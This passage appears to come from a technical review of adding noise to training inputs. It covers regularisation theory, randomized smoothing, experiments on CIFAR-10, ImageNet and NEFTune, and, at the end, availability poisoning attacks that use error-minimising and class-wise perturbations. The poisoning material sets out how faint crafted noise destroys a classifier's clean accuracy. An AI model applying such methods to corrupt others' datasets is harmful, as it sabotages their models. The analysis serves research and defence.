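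The error-minimising perturbation here is a shift toward the label. It does limited damage because the second feature is also informative on clean inputs. However much weight that feature receives, the clean error cannot exceed 15.9%, the error of using it alone. The damage is greater if the attacker can create a shortcut. For example, the attacker might add a third feature with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and shift it by 0.1 toward the label in the training data. Its weight becomes 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, and training error drops to almost zero. On clean inputs, the large weight multiplies the feature's ordinary variation so much that it outweighs the other two features, and the classifier errs on 42% of inputs.

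Tao and colleagues also show why adversarial training should limit such attacks. Every clean input lies within the attacker's budget of its altered version, so the worst loss within that budget around the altered input is at least as large as the clean loss. Training that lowers the worst loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. In the two-feature example, with a budget of 0.2 per feature, the most resistant linear classifier ignores the second feature after a shift against the label, and its clean error is 15.9% instead of 50%. After a shift toward the label, the error is 8.0% instead of 10.3%. But the same training on unaltered data also makes the classifier ignore the second feature, which raises the error from 7.9% to 15.9%. The bound fails if the defender assumes a smaller budget than the attacker used.

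### Random and crafted changes within the same budget

The 10,000 weak features are a simplified model of a photograph, which here consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the photograph's position along one direction, given by a list u of 3,072 weights whose squares add up to 1. A perturbation δ moves the photograph along this direction by u·δ.

For noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, each entry has a standard deviation of (8/255)/√3 ≈ 0.018. The displacement u·δ has the same standard deviation, regardless of the number of pixels, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An attacker instead gives each entry the full 8/255 with the sign of the matching weight, so all contributions have the same sign and the displacement is 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights come from a random direction, this sum averages about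 √(2d/π), which is 44 for d = 3,072. The attacker's change therefore moves the photograph by about 1.4, about 77 times as far as the noise typically does.

Total length explains little of this difference, since the noise has a length of about 1.0 and the crafted change 1.74. On average, only 1/3,072 of the noise's squared length lies along any given direction, while about 64% of the crafted change's squared length lies along a single direction.

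An attacker's advantage also depends on how the classifier weights the pixels, and is greatest when it combines weak evidence from many of them. If the classifier relied on a single pixel, a crafted change could move the photograph by only 0.031, less than twice the noise's standard deviation. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites several analyses which found that networks with random weights respond almost linearly to small changes around an input. The calculation should therefore be a reasonable guide to how crafted changes move such a network's output, though trained networks may respond less linearly.

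Poisoning a training set takes more than moving one photograph's score, however. If the photographs' perturbations had unrelated directions, their effects on a linear boundary would largely cancel over the dataset, like independent noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that one common way of crafting perturbations avoids this cancellation. They study a two-layer network with random weights, f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx), where the matrix W turns the input into m hidden values, σ replaces negative values with zero, and the weights a combine the results into one output. For each example, they compute a perturbation from a single step that increases the loss.

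The slope of the output at x is WᵀDₓa, where Dₓ keeps the hidden units that are active for x and removes the others. Different photographs activate different units, so their slopes differ, but they all resemble the fixed direction Wᵀa, which uses every unit. In a simplified calculation where each unit is active with probability one half, independently of everything else, the dot product of the slope and Wᵀa averages ½, with a variance of about 5/(4m) + 1/d. For d = 3,072 input numbers and m = 4,000 hidden units, the standard deviation is about 0.025, so zero is about twenty standard deviations below the average.

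The loss-increasing step multiplies the slope by a negative number if the label is +1 and a positive one if it is −1. Projecting the perturbation onto Wᵀa therefore reveals the label for practically every example. Reversing the step to lower the loss only swaps the signs. A set of sample-wise perturbations can therefore have a large average component for each class, which is the condition for the first-order term not to vanish. The proof extends to networks whose weights have changed only slightly from their random initial values. Zhang and colleagues found that the separation is less clean outside these conditions, for example when training uses a high learning rate, but that the perturbations remain much easier to classify than the original photographs.

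Perturbations that a linear classifier can separate on their own may be harder to separate once they are added to photographs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can also separate the perturbed inputs if the number of input dimensions is much larger than the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training photographs, so this result does not cover it.

### Enclosed classes and curved boundaries

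Independent noise can also move a curved boundary. If the boundary is flat and examples are equally dense on both sides, noise carries equal numbers across in each direction, and the best boundary stays in place. Now suppose that one class fills a ball of radius R in d dimensions and the other class surrounds it. When d is large, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so it moves a point near the surface nearly parallel to the surface. Because the surface curves away, the point ends up outside the ball.

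The size of the effect follows from Pythagoras' theorem. A classifier trained with noise sees a point at distance r from the centre and has to judge where the point was before the noise. If the two classes have equal density, the original point was at a squared distance of about r² + dσ², where σ is the noise's standard deviation in each dimension. The original was probably inside the ball only if this is less than R². The learned boundary therefore lies at a radius of about

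√(R² − dσ²)

For R = 1, d = 3,072 and σ = 0.01, the radius shrinks to √(1 − 0.307) = 0.83. At σ = 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018, the class disappears.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) established this kind of shrinkage for randomised smoothing in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. Under equal density the calculation is the same, because a smoothed classifier assigns a point to the ball if more than half of its noisy copies fall inside. In their numerical results for two classes and R = 1, the ball vanished at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and 0.141 in fifty. The formula above predicts 0.577 and 0.141, so it is rough in few dimensions and accurate in many. They also proved that with two classes, cone-shaped regions retreat from their tips by an amount proportional to σ.

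Equal density is a much stronger assumption for training noise than it seems. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.01 has about 19 trillion times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so if the surrounding class had the same density as the enclosed one, even a thin shell around the ball would contain nearly all the examples. Image datasets usually have similar numbers of examples per class, so a compact class must be far denser than a class spread over a larger region.

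With balanced classes, training noise can expand the region assigned to the more compact class. In one example on a line, half the points are at 0 in class A, 40% are at −1 in class B, and the remaining 10% are at 10, also in class B. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, class B still has the higher density at −1, by 0.40 to 0.30 in relative terms, but with a standard deviation of 2, class A does, by 0.44 to 0.40. The best classifier for the noisier data then mislabels every clean example at −1, an error of 40%. Mohapatra and colleagues use the same arrangement of points to show that a compact class can expand into the region of a more spread-out class.

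Whether an enclosed class's region grows or shrinks therefore depends on the relative densities near its boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that expansion during training only partly offsets the shrinkage that occurs when the finished classifier averages over noise. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) also describes the offset as partial at moderate and high noise.

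The example on the line also has a noise level above which the best noise-trained classifier can no longer fit the clean training points. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) proves that such a threshold exists more generally. Above it, a model may be unable to fit some labellings of the training set that it could fit with less noise. This limits overfitting, as with the stray blue dot, but it also rules out small islands that are correct.

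### Unequal errors between groups

The same independent noise can harm some classes more than others. In the two-feature example, it harms both classes equally because they are equally common and mirror each other. If class +1 instead makes up only a tenth of the data, a classifier trained on clean inputs needs stronger evidence to predict that class, and it mislabels 26% of the rare class and 1.4% of the common one. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.3 raises the error on clean inputs to 54% for the rare class and lowers it to 1.1% for the common one. The noise makes the features less reliable, so the classifier relies more on how common each class is.

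*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves a related result for linear regression. The fitted line can be less accurate for one group of people than for another, even when both groups have the same true relation between a feature and a target, every person's feature carries equally strong independent noise, and data is unlimited. This happens because the noise attenuates the line's slope, which pulls predictions toward the average of the whole population.

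In the paper's worked example, the target equals the true feature z. One group has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the other has mean 4 and variance 1. The first group is twice as large, so the population has mean 2 and variance 8/3. (One sentence in the paper reverses the group sizes, but its fitted line requires these sizes.) Adding noise of variance 1 to the feature reduces the slope of the fitted line from 1 to (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11. On average, the line overestimates the first group by 0.27 and underestimates the second by 0.55, with mean squared errors of 0.64 and 0.90 respectively. If z were a student's real knowledge and the noisy feature an exam score, the predictions would systematically underestimate the smaller, stronger group.

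Giving the model each person's group removes the average over- and underestimation and lowers the squared errors to 0.34 and 0.52. But the model's predictions then differ by 1.8 for two people with the same noisy score and different groups, even though the true relation does not depend on the group. Khani and Liang show that this difference grows with the noise and with the distance between the group means. More data would not remove it, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

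They also added noise to three real datasets that violate the proof's assumptions. For crime rates in US communities, where the groups differ in both mean and variance, the gap in squared error widened as the noise increased. For law students' grades, grouped by sex, the means and variances were similar and the gap did not widen.

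## Experiments with randomly perturbed training inputs

In theory, independent noise helps most when a flexible model has few examples, and strong noise lowers accuracy on clean inputs. An experiment can test these predictions only if it reports accuracy on clean and corrupted inputs separately, since a model may do better on noisy test images simply because it was trained on noisy images.

### Early experiments on small networks

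*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) credits Sietsma and Dow with pioneering work on the benefits of Gaussian noise in training inputs. Their 1991 paper, *Creating artificial neural networks that generalize*, set out to test a different idea, that networks with few units in the first hidden layer generalise better than networks with many. They trained large networks on a classification task, removed the units that seemed redundant, and measured generalisation on noisy versions of the training inputs and on new patterns from each class. The pruned networks still classified the training set correctly but generalised worse than larger ones, and the idea failed for networks trained with noisy inputs. This fits the view that adding noise is an alternative to making the model smaller.

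*The effects of adding noise during backpropagation training on a generalization performance* (An, 1996) compared the effects of adding noise to a network's inputs, weights and outputs. Input noise improved generalisation on both test problems, a regression and a classification. Weight noise helped only with the classification, and output noise had practically no effect.

These networks were tiny by later standards. Modern image classifiers train on tens of thousands of photographs or more, usually with other regularisers, so there is less overfitting for input noise to prevent.

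### The German Aerospace Center study

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center tested random noise on photographs in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, with 45,000 photographs for training, 5,000 for validation and the usual 10,000 for testing. Training lasted 100 epochs, and they kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss. They ran every setting ten times and reported the average.

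They damaged the training images in three ways, each at three strengths:

| Corruption | What it does | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random number to every value; the strength is its standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turns random pixels to the lowest or highest value; the strength is the share of pixels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
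| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours; the strength is the width of the average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For each corruption and strength, they altered 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images, chosen at random. They then tested each network on the clean test set and on a copy with the same corruption applied to every image.

Salt-and-pepper noise gave the most striking result. A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of test images correctly when a fifth of their pixels were damaged. When 10 to 20% of the training images were damaged in the same way, accuracy on damaged test images rose to about 91%. This was close to the accuracy on clean images, which fell from around 92% with the mildest training noise to about 91% with the strongest. One likely reason is that this noise leaves four fifths of the pixels intact and sets the rest to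 extreme values, so a network can learn to discount the damaged pixels.

Blur, which destroys fine detail across the whole image, gave less favourable results. At the strongest blur setting, a network trained on sharp images was right on only about 20% of blurred ones. Adding 10 to 20% blurred images to the training set raised this to over 80%. Clean accuracy stayed around 92% with mild blur, but Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report a drop of around 20% with moderate and strong blur as the share of blurred training images grew. Their conclusion that noise has a minimal effect on clean accuracy applies to training sets with 10% noisy images, not to sets that are mostly blurred.

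Adding Gaussian noise to as little as 5% of the training images substantially improved accuracy on noisy test images. Accuracy on clean images remained fairly stable when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 but declined at 0.3 and 0.5, especially when many training images were noisy. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues judged 0.1 or 0.3 the best compromise. For all three corruptions, altering more than 5 to 10% of the training images brought little further improvement on corrupted images.

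These perturbations are large compared with an 8/255 budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Replacing a fifth of the values with 0 or 1 at random changes an image by a root-mean-square amount of at least 0.22, about seven times 8/255. Blur is also not random, since it changes a given photograph in the same way every time. The study is therefore good evidence about the effects of visible damage but weaker evidence about those of faint noise.

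### The claim of implicit regularisation

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that small amounts of noise act as an "implicit regularizer" and improve generalisation. Researchers disagree on what "implicit" means. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) reports that some authors count altering the training data as explicit regularisation, but the paper reserves that term for techniques that restrict the model independently of the data. Both definitions assume that the noise has a regularising effect.

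Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues cite a sharp drop in test loss and a sharp rise in test accuracy as evidence of a regularising effect, but both occurred on test images with the same corruption as the training images. If a classifier is trained only on daytime photographs, replacing a tenth of them with night photographs will make it do better at night, but nobody would call the night photographs a regulariser. They show the model the conditions in which it will work, which can also explain why training on images with salt-and-pepper noise improves recognition of images with that noise.

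The network overfitted somewhat when trained on clean data for 200 epochs, reaching more than 99% accuracy on its training images but about 93% on validation images. Noise that regularised the network should have narrowed this gap by raising clean accuracy. Instead, clean accuracy stayed level or fell, and for salt-and-pepper noise and blur the clean test loss generally rose with the share of noisy images.

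The researchers trained networks on each of three corruptions and had test sets for all three, but they report accuracy only when the training and test corruptions matched. Accuracy on unfamiliar corruptions would also have been informative. If training with Gaussian noise had improved accuracy on blurred images, familiarity with the damage could not have explained the improvement. The study does not establish that the noise regularises. It shows that a little exposure to an expected kind of damage protects a network against it with little downside, which is useful to someone who knows what faults a camera will have.

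### Tuned noise and clean accuracy

Ferianc and colleagues tested noise as a regulariser more directly. They compared a dozen ways of adding randomness during training, and a baseline with none of them, on several kinds of data. For photographs, the baseline did not use the random crops and mirror images that most trainers use, so noise had plenty of overfitting to prevent.

They first tuned the baseline's learning rate and its penalty on large weights, then kept both fixed while tuning each kind of noise. For Gaussian input noise, a search program tried 50 settings and chose the one with the lowest loss on clean validation data. It could vary the standard deviation, between 0.0001 and 0.1, and how often the noise was applied. They trained the model three times with each chosen setting. The corrupted test images covered 19 kinds of damage, each at five strengths.

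The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks misclassified, with clean error before the slash and corrupted error after it. AugMix applies chains of ordinary image operations and mixes the results.

| Training method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 16.3 / 20.2 | 12.0 / 32.3 | 44.7 / 61.5 | 54.2 / 75.7 |
| Gaussian input noise | 16.5 / 20.2 | 12.0 / 32.0 | 44.3 / 61.1 | 53.3 / 75.1 |
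| Random crops and mirror images | 14.7 / 18.6 | 5.4 / 27.9 | 26.5 / 52.6 | 39.7 / 67.7 |
| AugMix | 12.3 / 15.7 | 7.5 / 18.8 | 30.1 / 46.1 | 42.5 / 61.6 |

On CIFAR-10, tuned Gaussian noise barely changed the clean error, which was 12.02% with noise and 12.04% without, whereas crops and mirror images more than halved it to 5.39%. The networks were therefore overfitting in a way that crops and mirror images could prevent. TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, was the only dataset on which Gaussian noise lowered the clean error by more than the usual variation between runs, and the gain was less than one percentage point. Gaussian noise also did not clearly improve calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right.

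Part of the explanation may be that crops and mirror images resemble real variation between photographs. The test set could easily include a mirrored truck, but it would include a truck with independent noise on every pixel only if the camera was poor. This also fits the Swiss roll experiment of Jacobsen and colleagues, in which only noise that stayed on or near the surface reduced the error.

However, choosing the noise by its effect on clean validation loss favours weak noise, and the search could not go above 0.1. Noise weak enough to leave clean accuracy unharmed did not prepare the networks for snow, fog or heavy grain, which is probably why accuracy on corrupted inputs barely moved either.

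Gaussian input noise did help on tabular data. Ferianc and colleagues used small networks to predict quantities such as the strength of concrete and the resistance of a yacht's hull. Adding Gaussian noise to weights, hidden layers or inputs was among the most useful ways to lower the squared error on clean test data. These datasets contain hundreds or a few thousand examples, compared with tens of thousands in CIFAR-10, so the result agrees with the theory that noise helps most when data is scarce. The best noise settings did not transfer well between datasets, so a trainer would have to tune them for each one.

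Levi and colleagues tested stronger noise on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared networks trained on pixels with added noise of standard deviation 0.4 with networks trained on clean pixels and one extra random input. The two methods performed about equally well on test images with noise of 0.4, but training on noisy pixels gave significantly worse results on clean images. The researchers attribute this to the network's ability to learn to ignore a separate random input by reducing its weights, which it cannot do with noise already mixed into the pixels.

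### Whether noise protects against other corruptions

If training with Gaussian noise makes a network more accurate on blurred or foggy photographs, the training has done more than familiarise the network with grain. Early results were discouraging. According to Ferianc and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of noise could outperform people on that noise without improving on other kinds.

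*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways of adding Gaussian noise. One added noise to the whole image, with a standard deviation drawn at random up to a fixed maximum. The other, called Patch Gaussian, added noise to a randomly placed square. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, squares about 25 pixels wide worked best, so a square near the edge still left much of the image untouched. All networks, including the baselines, also trained with crops and mirror images.

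Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, argued that whole-image noise had performed poorly because researchers had used it badly. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained it further with Gaussian noise. They left half of the images in each training step clean and tried each noise strength separately. They tested on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of 15 corruptions, each at five strengths.

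The right-hand column of the table covers only corruptions other than noise, such as blur, weather and compression. It gives the change in the number of errors relative to a network trained without noise.

| Study and network | Training noise | Clean accuracy | Errors on other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues, Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Whole image | 96.2% → 94.1% | −0.5% |
| The same | Patches | 96.2% → 96.6% | −14% |
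| Lopes and colleagues, Shake-Shake on CIFAR-10 | Whole image | 96.8% → 94.6% | +11% |
| The same | Patches | 96.8% → 97.2% | −22% |
| Lopes and colleagues, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Whole image | 76.4% → 75.6% | −0.9% |
| The same | Patches | 76.4% → 76.0% | −3% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Whole image, half of each batch clean | 76.1% → 75.9% | −8% |

The two studies average errors slightly differently, so small differences between their results mean little. In Lopes and colleagues' experiments, whole-image noise lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points. The Wide ResNet's clean error rate rose by more than half, from 3.8% to 5.9%. It made about 11% fewer errors across all corruptions, but almost all of that improvement came from noisy test images. The Shake-Shake network became worse at handling corruptions other than noise.

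Patch noise improved both clean accuracy and accuracy on other corruptions in the two CIFAR-10 networks. This is much better evidence of regularisation than a gain on the kind of noise used in training. Lopes and colleagues suggest that the patches make a network less sensitive to meaningless fine detail, while the untouched part of the image still lets it learn from meaningful fine detail. The result was less clear on ImageNet, where patches lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.4 points but raised the larger ResNet-200's by 0.1. The researchers also chose patch sizes and noise strengths partly by accuracy on the clean test set, which tends to exaggerate small gains because the chosen settings may happen to suit those particular images.

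Rusak and colleagues found a substantial improvement on other corruptions, with hardly any loss of accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on blur, weather and digital damage rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and accuracy over all 15 corruptions, including noise, rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. They attribute the difference from earlier work to careful tuning and to the use of clean images in each training step. Starting from a trained network, which already had useful features to preserve, may also have helped. They did not test these changes one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

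They chose the noise strength using the benchmark itself, so the reported gain is probably somewhat optimistic. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, roughly sixteen times 8/255. At that level, the noise pushes a mid-grey pixel value past black or white in about a third of draws. This noise makes the picture very grainy and is too strong for Bishop's small-noise expansion to describe well.

Drawing the strength at random from five smaller values, between 0.08 and 0.38, fully preserved clean accuracy but raised accuracy on other corruptions only to 45.2%, compared with 47.1% for the fixed value of 0.5. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found 0.5 too strong on CIFAR-10 and preferred 0.1 or 0.3. A strength that works for photographs 224 pixels wide may well be too high for photographs 32 pixels wide, where each object covers fewer pixels and the network has fewer to average over.

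Rusak and colleagues also tested the networks against worst-case changes of at most 0.001 to each value, a limit about thirty times smaller than 8/255. Under this attack, the ordinary network classified 18.1% of images correctly and the noise-trained network 28.1%. A network with adversarial training reached 58.5%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 60.5%, compared with about 75% for the other two.

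The 2026 paper *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* claims gains on clean inputs as well. This is plausible given Patch Gaussian, which also mixes noisy and clean material. Together, the experiments on photographs suggest that independent noise over whole images is a weak regulariser for clean accuracy, and that it protects against other corruptions only when it is strong and the network also trains on clean images.

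### Losses in individual classes

Average accuracy can hide damage to a single class. Suppose noise training reduces accuracy on cats in CIFAR-10 by five points and doesn't change accuracy on the other nine classes. Average accuracy falls by only half a point, which a trainer might accept in exchange for robustness.

The clearest evidence of such losses concerns crops and colour changes, which are larger than the perturbations considered here and have a different structure. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) recounts that Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in 2022 that these alterations can make a network's accuracy vary more between classes. In their best-known example, adding random crops when training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. This is one class picked from a thousand, and the drop amounts to 11 of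 its 50 validation photographs. But they also found large losses from weight decay, which penalises large weights and does not alter the images, so class-level harm may be a side effect of regularisation in general.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko et al., 2024) examined why altering training images lowers accuracy on some classes, using improved ImageNet labels that allow several correct classes per photograph. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, appeared in the same pictures as other classes, or differed from them only in fine details. Altering the images made the network favour one closely related class over another, and in many of the apparent losses the new answer was also correct. Some losses remained under the improved labels, but altering the images of the affected classes differently reduced them.

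Independent noise could plausibly have a similar effect. It hides fine detail, so accuracy should fall more for classes that differ only in texture than for classes that differ in overall shape. Noise can also shrink the region of one class and expand that of its neighbour, according to Mohapatra and colleagues' analysis of randomised smoothing.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues give accuracies for individual classes only for networks trained on clean images. After 100 epochs, these ranged from 83.7% for cats and 88.6% for dogs to 96.5% for cars. Cats and dogs are the obvious classes to watch in a noise experiment because the network already classifies them least accurately. The published averages don't show whether noise lowered accuracy on these two classes further.

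*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures class-level harm by the difference in accuracy between the best and worst classes. If altering the training images widens this range, the alteration has increased the inequality between classes. In the clean German Aerospace Center network, the range is 12.8 points. The range is easy to compute but can miss a loss in a class that is neither the best nor the worst. In that network, accuracy on deer could fall from 93.8% to 84% without changing the range, because cats would still be the worst class and cars the best. Listing the accuracy of every class is safer because it would show such a loss.

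### Noise in language models

Researchers can add 8/255 to a pixel, but they can't change a word by a similarly small amount, because text is discrete. Language models first convert each token, a word or part of one, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers can perturb these numbers instead.

Ferianc and colleagues tested training noise on two text-classification tasks, sorting news messages into 20 topics and judging whether film reviews were positive. About half of the kinds of noise lowered the error on clean text. The best methods were dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units; label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain; and ODS, which computes input changes from the model's own predictions. Plain Gaussian input noise was not among the best methods. They did not measure accuracy on corrupted text because they lacked a suitable set of corruptions.

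The best-known positive result is NEFTune, a method that Jain and colleagues introduced in 2023 for instruction tuning. In instruction tuning, a trainer takes a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on example questions and answers. NEFTune draws fresh random numbers between −1 and 1 for every entry of every embedding and multiplies them by

α / √(Ld)

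where L is the number of tokens in the example, d is the number of entries per embedding and α sets the strength. With α = 5, 256 tokens and 4,096 entries per token, the multiplier is 5/1,024, or about 0.005. The division by √(Ld) keeps the total length of the perturbation at about α/√3 = 2.9 regardless of the length of the text. The noise is independent of the answer, and the finished model runs without it.

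Jain and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on a set of instructions called Alpaca. They measured the result with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The model won 29.8% of these comparisons when tuned without noise and 64.7% when tuned with random noise added to the training inputs. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning with fixed correct answers hardly changed.

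The meaning of the increase is therefore debatable. The noise made the model's answers considerably longer without making it more knowledgeable, and automatic judges tend to prefer long answers. AlpacaEval's developers later showed that telling a model to be more or less wordy changes its score considerably, and they published a version that corrects for length. Jain and colleagues had already tested this objection by forcing an ordinarily tuned model to write longer answers. Its score rose by less than with the noise, so length does not seem to explain the whole gain.

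The experiments also showed more direct signs of regularisation. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training examples but a slightly lower loss on new ones, and its answers copied less of the wording in the training data, as expected if noise reduces overfitting. But the improvement in test loss was small compared with the gain on AlpacaEval.

SymNoise, a successor to NEFTune, replaced NEFTune's random numbers with symmetric pairs of perturbations and raised the AlpacaEval score for the same model and data to 69.0%. Its main result uses the same kind of judge, so it doesn't show whether the gain comes from better answers or from a style that the judge scores highly.

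### What a trainer should measure

To check whether noise regularises a model, a trainer can start by comparing the model's accuracy on clean held-out data with its accuracy on the clean training examples. If noise lowers training accuracy and raises held-out accuracy, it has reduced overfitting. If both fall, the noise is too strong or the model has too little capacity to handle it.

The baseline trained without noise needs to be set up as carefully as the noisy model. In the German Aerospace Center study, training the clean network for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised its test accuracy from 92.9% to 94.2%, a larger change than the drop in clean accuracy caused by salt-and-pepper noise. Noise often slows learning, so comparing models after a fixed number of epochs can put the noisy one at a disadvantage. Leaving crops and mirror images out of the baseline can favour the noisy model, because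 noise may appear to cause a gain that these ordinary methods would have delivered anyway.

The trainer should report accuracy on the corruption used in training separately from accuracy on corruptions absent from training. The trainer should also choose the noise strength on validation data and use the test set only once. If the model will work with clean inputs, clean validation accuracy is the right criterion, but if the inputs will come from a camera known to produce grain, some of the validation images should contain similar grain.

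Measuring small differences in accuracy requires repeated runs and enough test images. An accuracy of 92% on 10,000 test photographs has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, but an accuracy of 84% on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as cats, with 1,000 test photographs has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. A one-point loss for cats could therefore be due to chance, but chance would not explain a five-point loss that recurs from run to run.

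Repeating the comparison on a tenth of the training data takes little compute and helps show whether noise acts as a regulariser. If it does, its benefit to clean accuracy should be larger with fewer examples, as in the one-feature model. If the gain appears only on noisy test images and does not depend on the amount of data, the model has more likely just learned to handle that kind of noise.

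## Experiments comparing random and crafted perturbations of equal size

Adding independent noise several times larger than 8/255 to training images often barely changes a network's accuracy on clean photographs. Availability attacks try to destroy that accuracy with changes too faint for people to notice. Huang and colleagues compared random and crafted perturbations with the same limit on the largest change, so their results show how much the kind of perturbation matters.

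### Separate and shared random noise

Huang and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training photograph by at most 8/255 per pixel value, trained a ResNet-18 on the stored results for 60 epochs, and tested it on unaltered photographs. The network still learned well when each training photograph had its own random noise. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports 90.5% accuracy with random noise and 94.6% without it in a similar test.

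Huang and colleagues then drew only ten random patterns, one for each class, and added each pattern to all the photographs in its class. From about the fifteenth epoch, the network learned little that was useful for clean photographs, although stopping training then would have avoided much of the damage. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) used class-wise random patterns that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 8/255. Their network ended at 10.0% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes.

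These patterns, which nobody had designed to mislead a network, did serious damage only when every photograph in a class had the same one, because the pattern then identified the class.

### Error-minimising noise

To compute error-minimising noise, Huang and colleagues adjusted a model and the perturbations together. For n training photographs, the objective is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ min over δᵢ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

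where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model f. The inner minimum finds the permitted perturbation that gives each photograph the lowest loss under the current model. The outer minimum trains the model on the altered photographs. This is called a min-min problem because both parts lower the same loss. Adversarial training has a maximum in place of the inner minimum.

For CIFAR-10, the program trains the model for ten steps, adjusts each photograph's perturbation in 20 small steps to lower the loss, and repeats this until the model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered photographs. The model gets little training between updates, so it is still poor at recognising the unaltered photographs. The noise can probably lower the loss fastest by encoding the label in a form the model can easily detect. For class-wise noise, the program builds up one perturbation over many photographs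 of the same class.

Error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test photographs from 94.8% to 19.9% when applied sample-wise, and from 95.0% to 16.4% when applied class-wise. Unlike random class-wise noise, error-minimising noise kept accuracy low throughout training, so stopping early did not help. The sample-wise noise also worked on networks other than the one used to compute it, limiting DenseNet-121 to 20.3% and VGG-11, an older and simpler design, to 29.0%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 96.0% to 8.2%.

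Class-wise noise could reduce accuracy even when it covered only part of the image. A randomly placed square of noise 16 pixels wide, covering a quarter of the image, reduced accuracy to 19.2%. With a square 8 pixels wide, accuracy was 87.2%.

With sample-wise noise, the loss on the altered photographs is close to zero only for the model that helped to create the noise. A new network starts with random weights and a high loss on the same photographs, so it has to learn something to lower that loss. The later experiments suggest that it learns the noise. Huang and colleagues' explanation, that the noise leaves the model with nothing to learn because the loss is already close to zero, therefore does not apply to a new network.

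### Mixing altered and clean photographs

Huang and colleagues also altered only part of the training set and compared a network trained on all the photographs with one trained on only the clean ones. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test photographs.

| Share of photographs altered | Clean photographs alone | With sample-wise altered photographs added | With class-wise altered photographs added |
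|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 87.2% |
| 100% | – | 19.9% | 16.4% |

The network was still far more accurate with 80% of the photographs altered than with 100% altered. Adding the 40,000 altered photographs to the clean ones raised accuracy from 84.3% to 86.9%. If they had been clean, accuracy would have been about 95%, so the noise removed roughly three quarters of the gain in accuracy they would have provided.

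A deep network can use the noise in the images that contain it and the picture content in the rest. The linear classifier with two features behaved differently because shifting some examples changed the single weight it applied to all of them.

Altering one entire class has a much larger effect than altering the same number of photographs at random. Huang and colleagues added noise to every bird image in the CIFAR-10 training set, a tenth of the data, and the trained network misclassified most clean birds but still recognised the other nine classes. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that when error-minimising noise was added to one randomly chosen class, accuracy was 2.4% on that class and 94.6% on the rest. The share of altered examples within each class therefore matters more than their share of the whole dataset.

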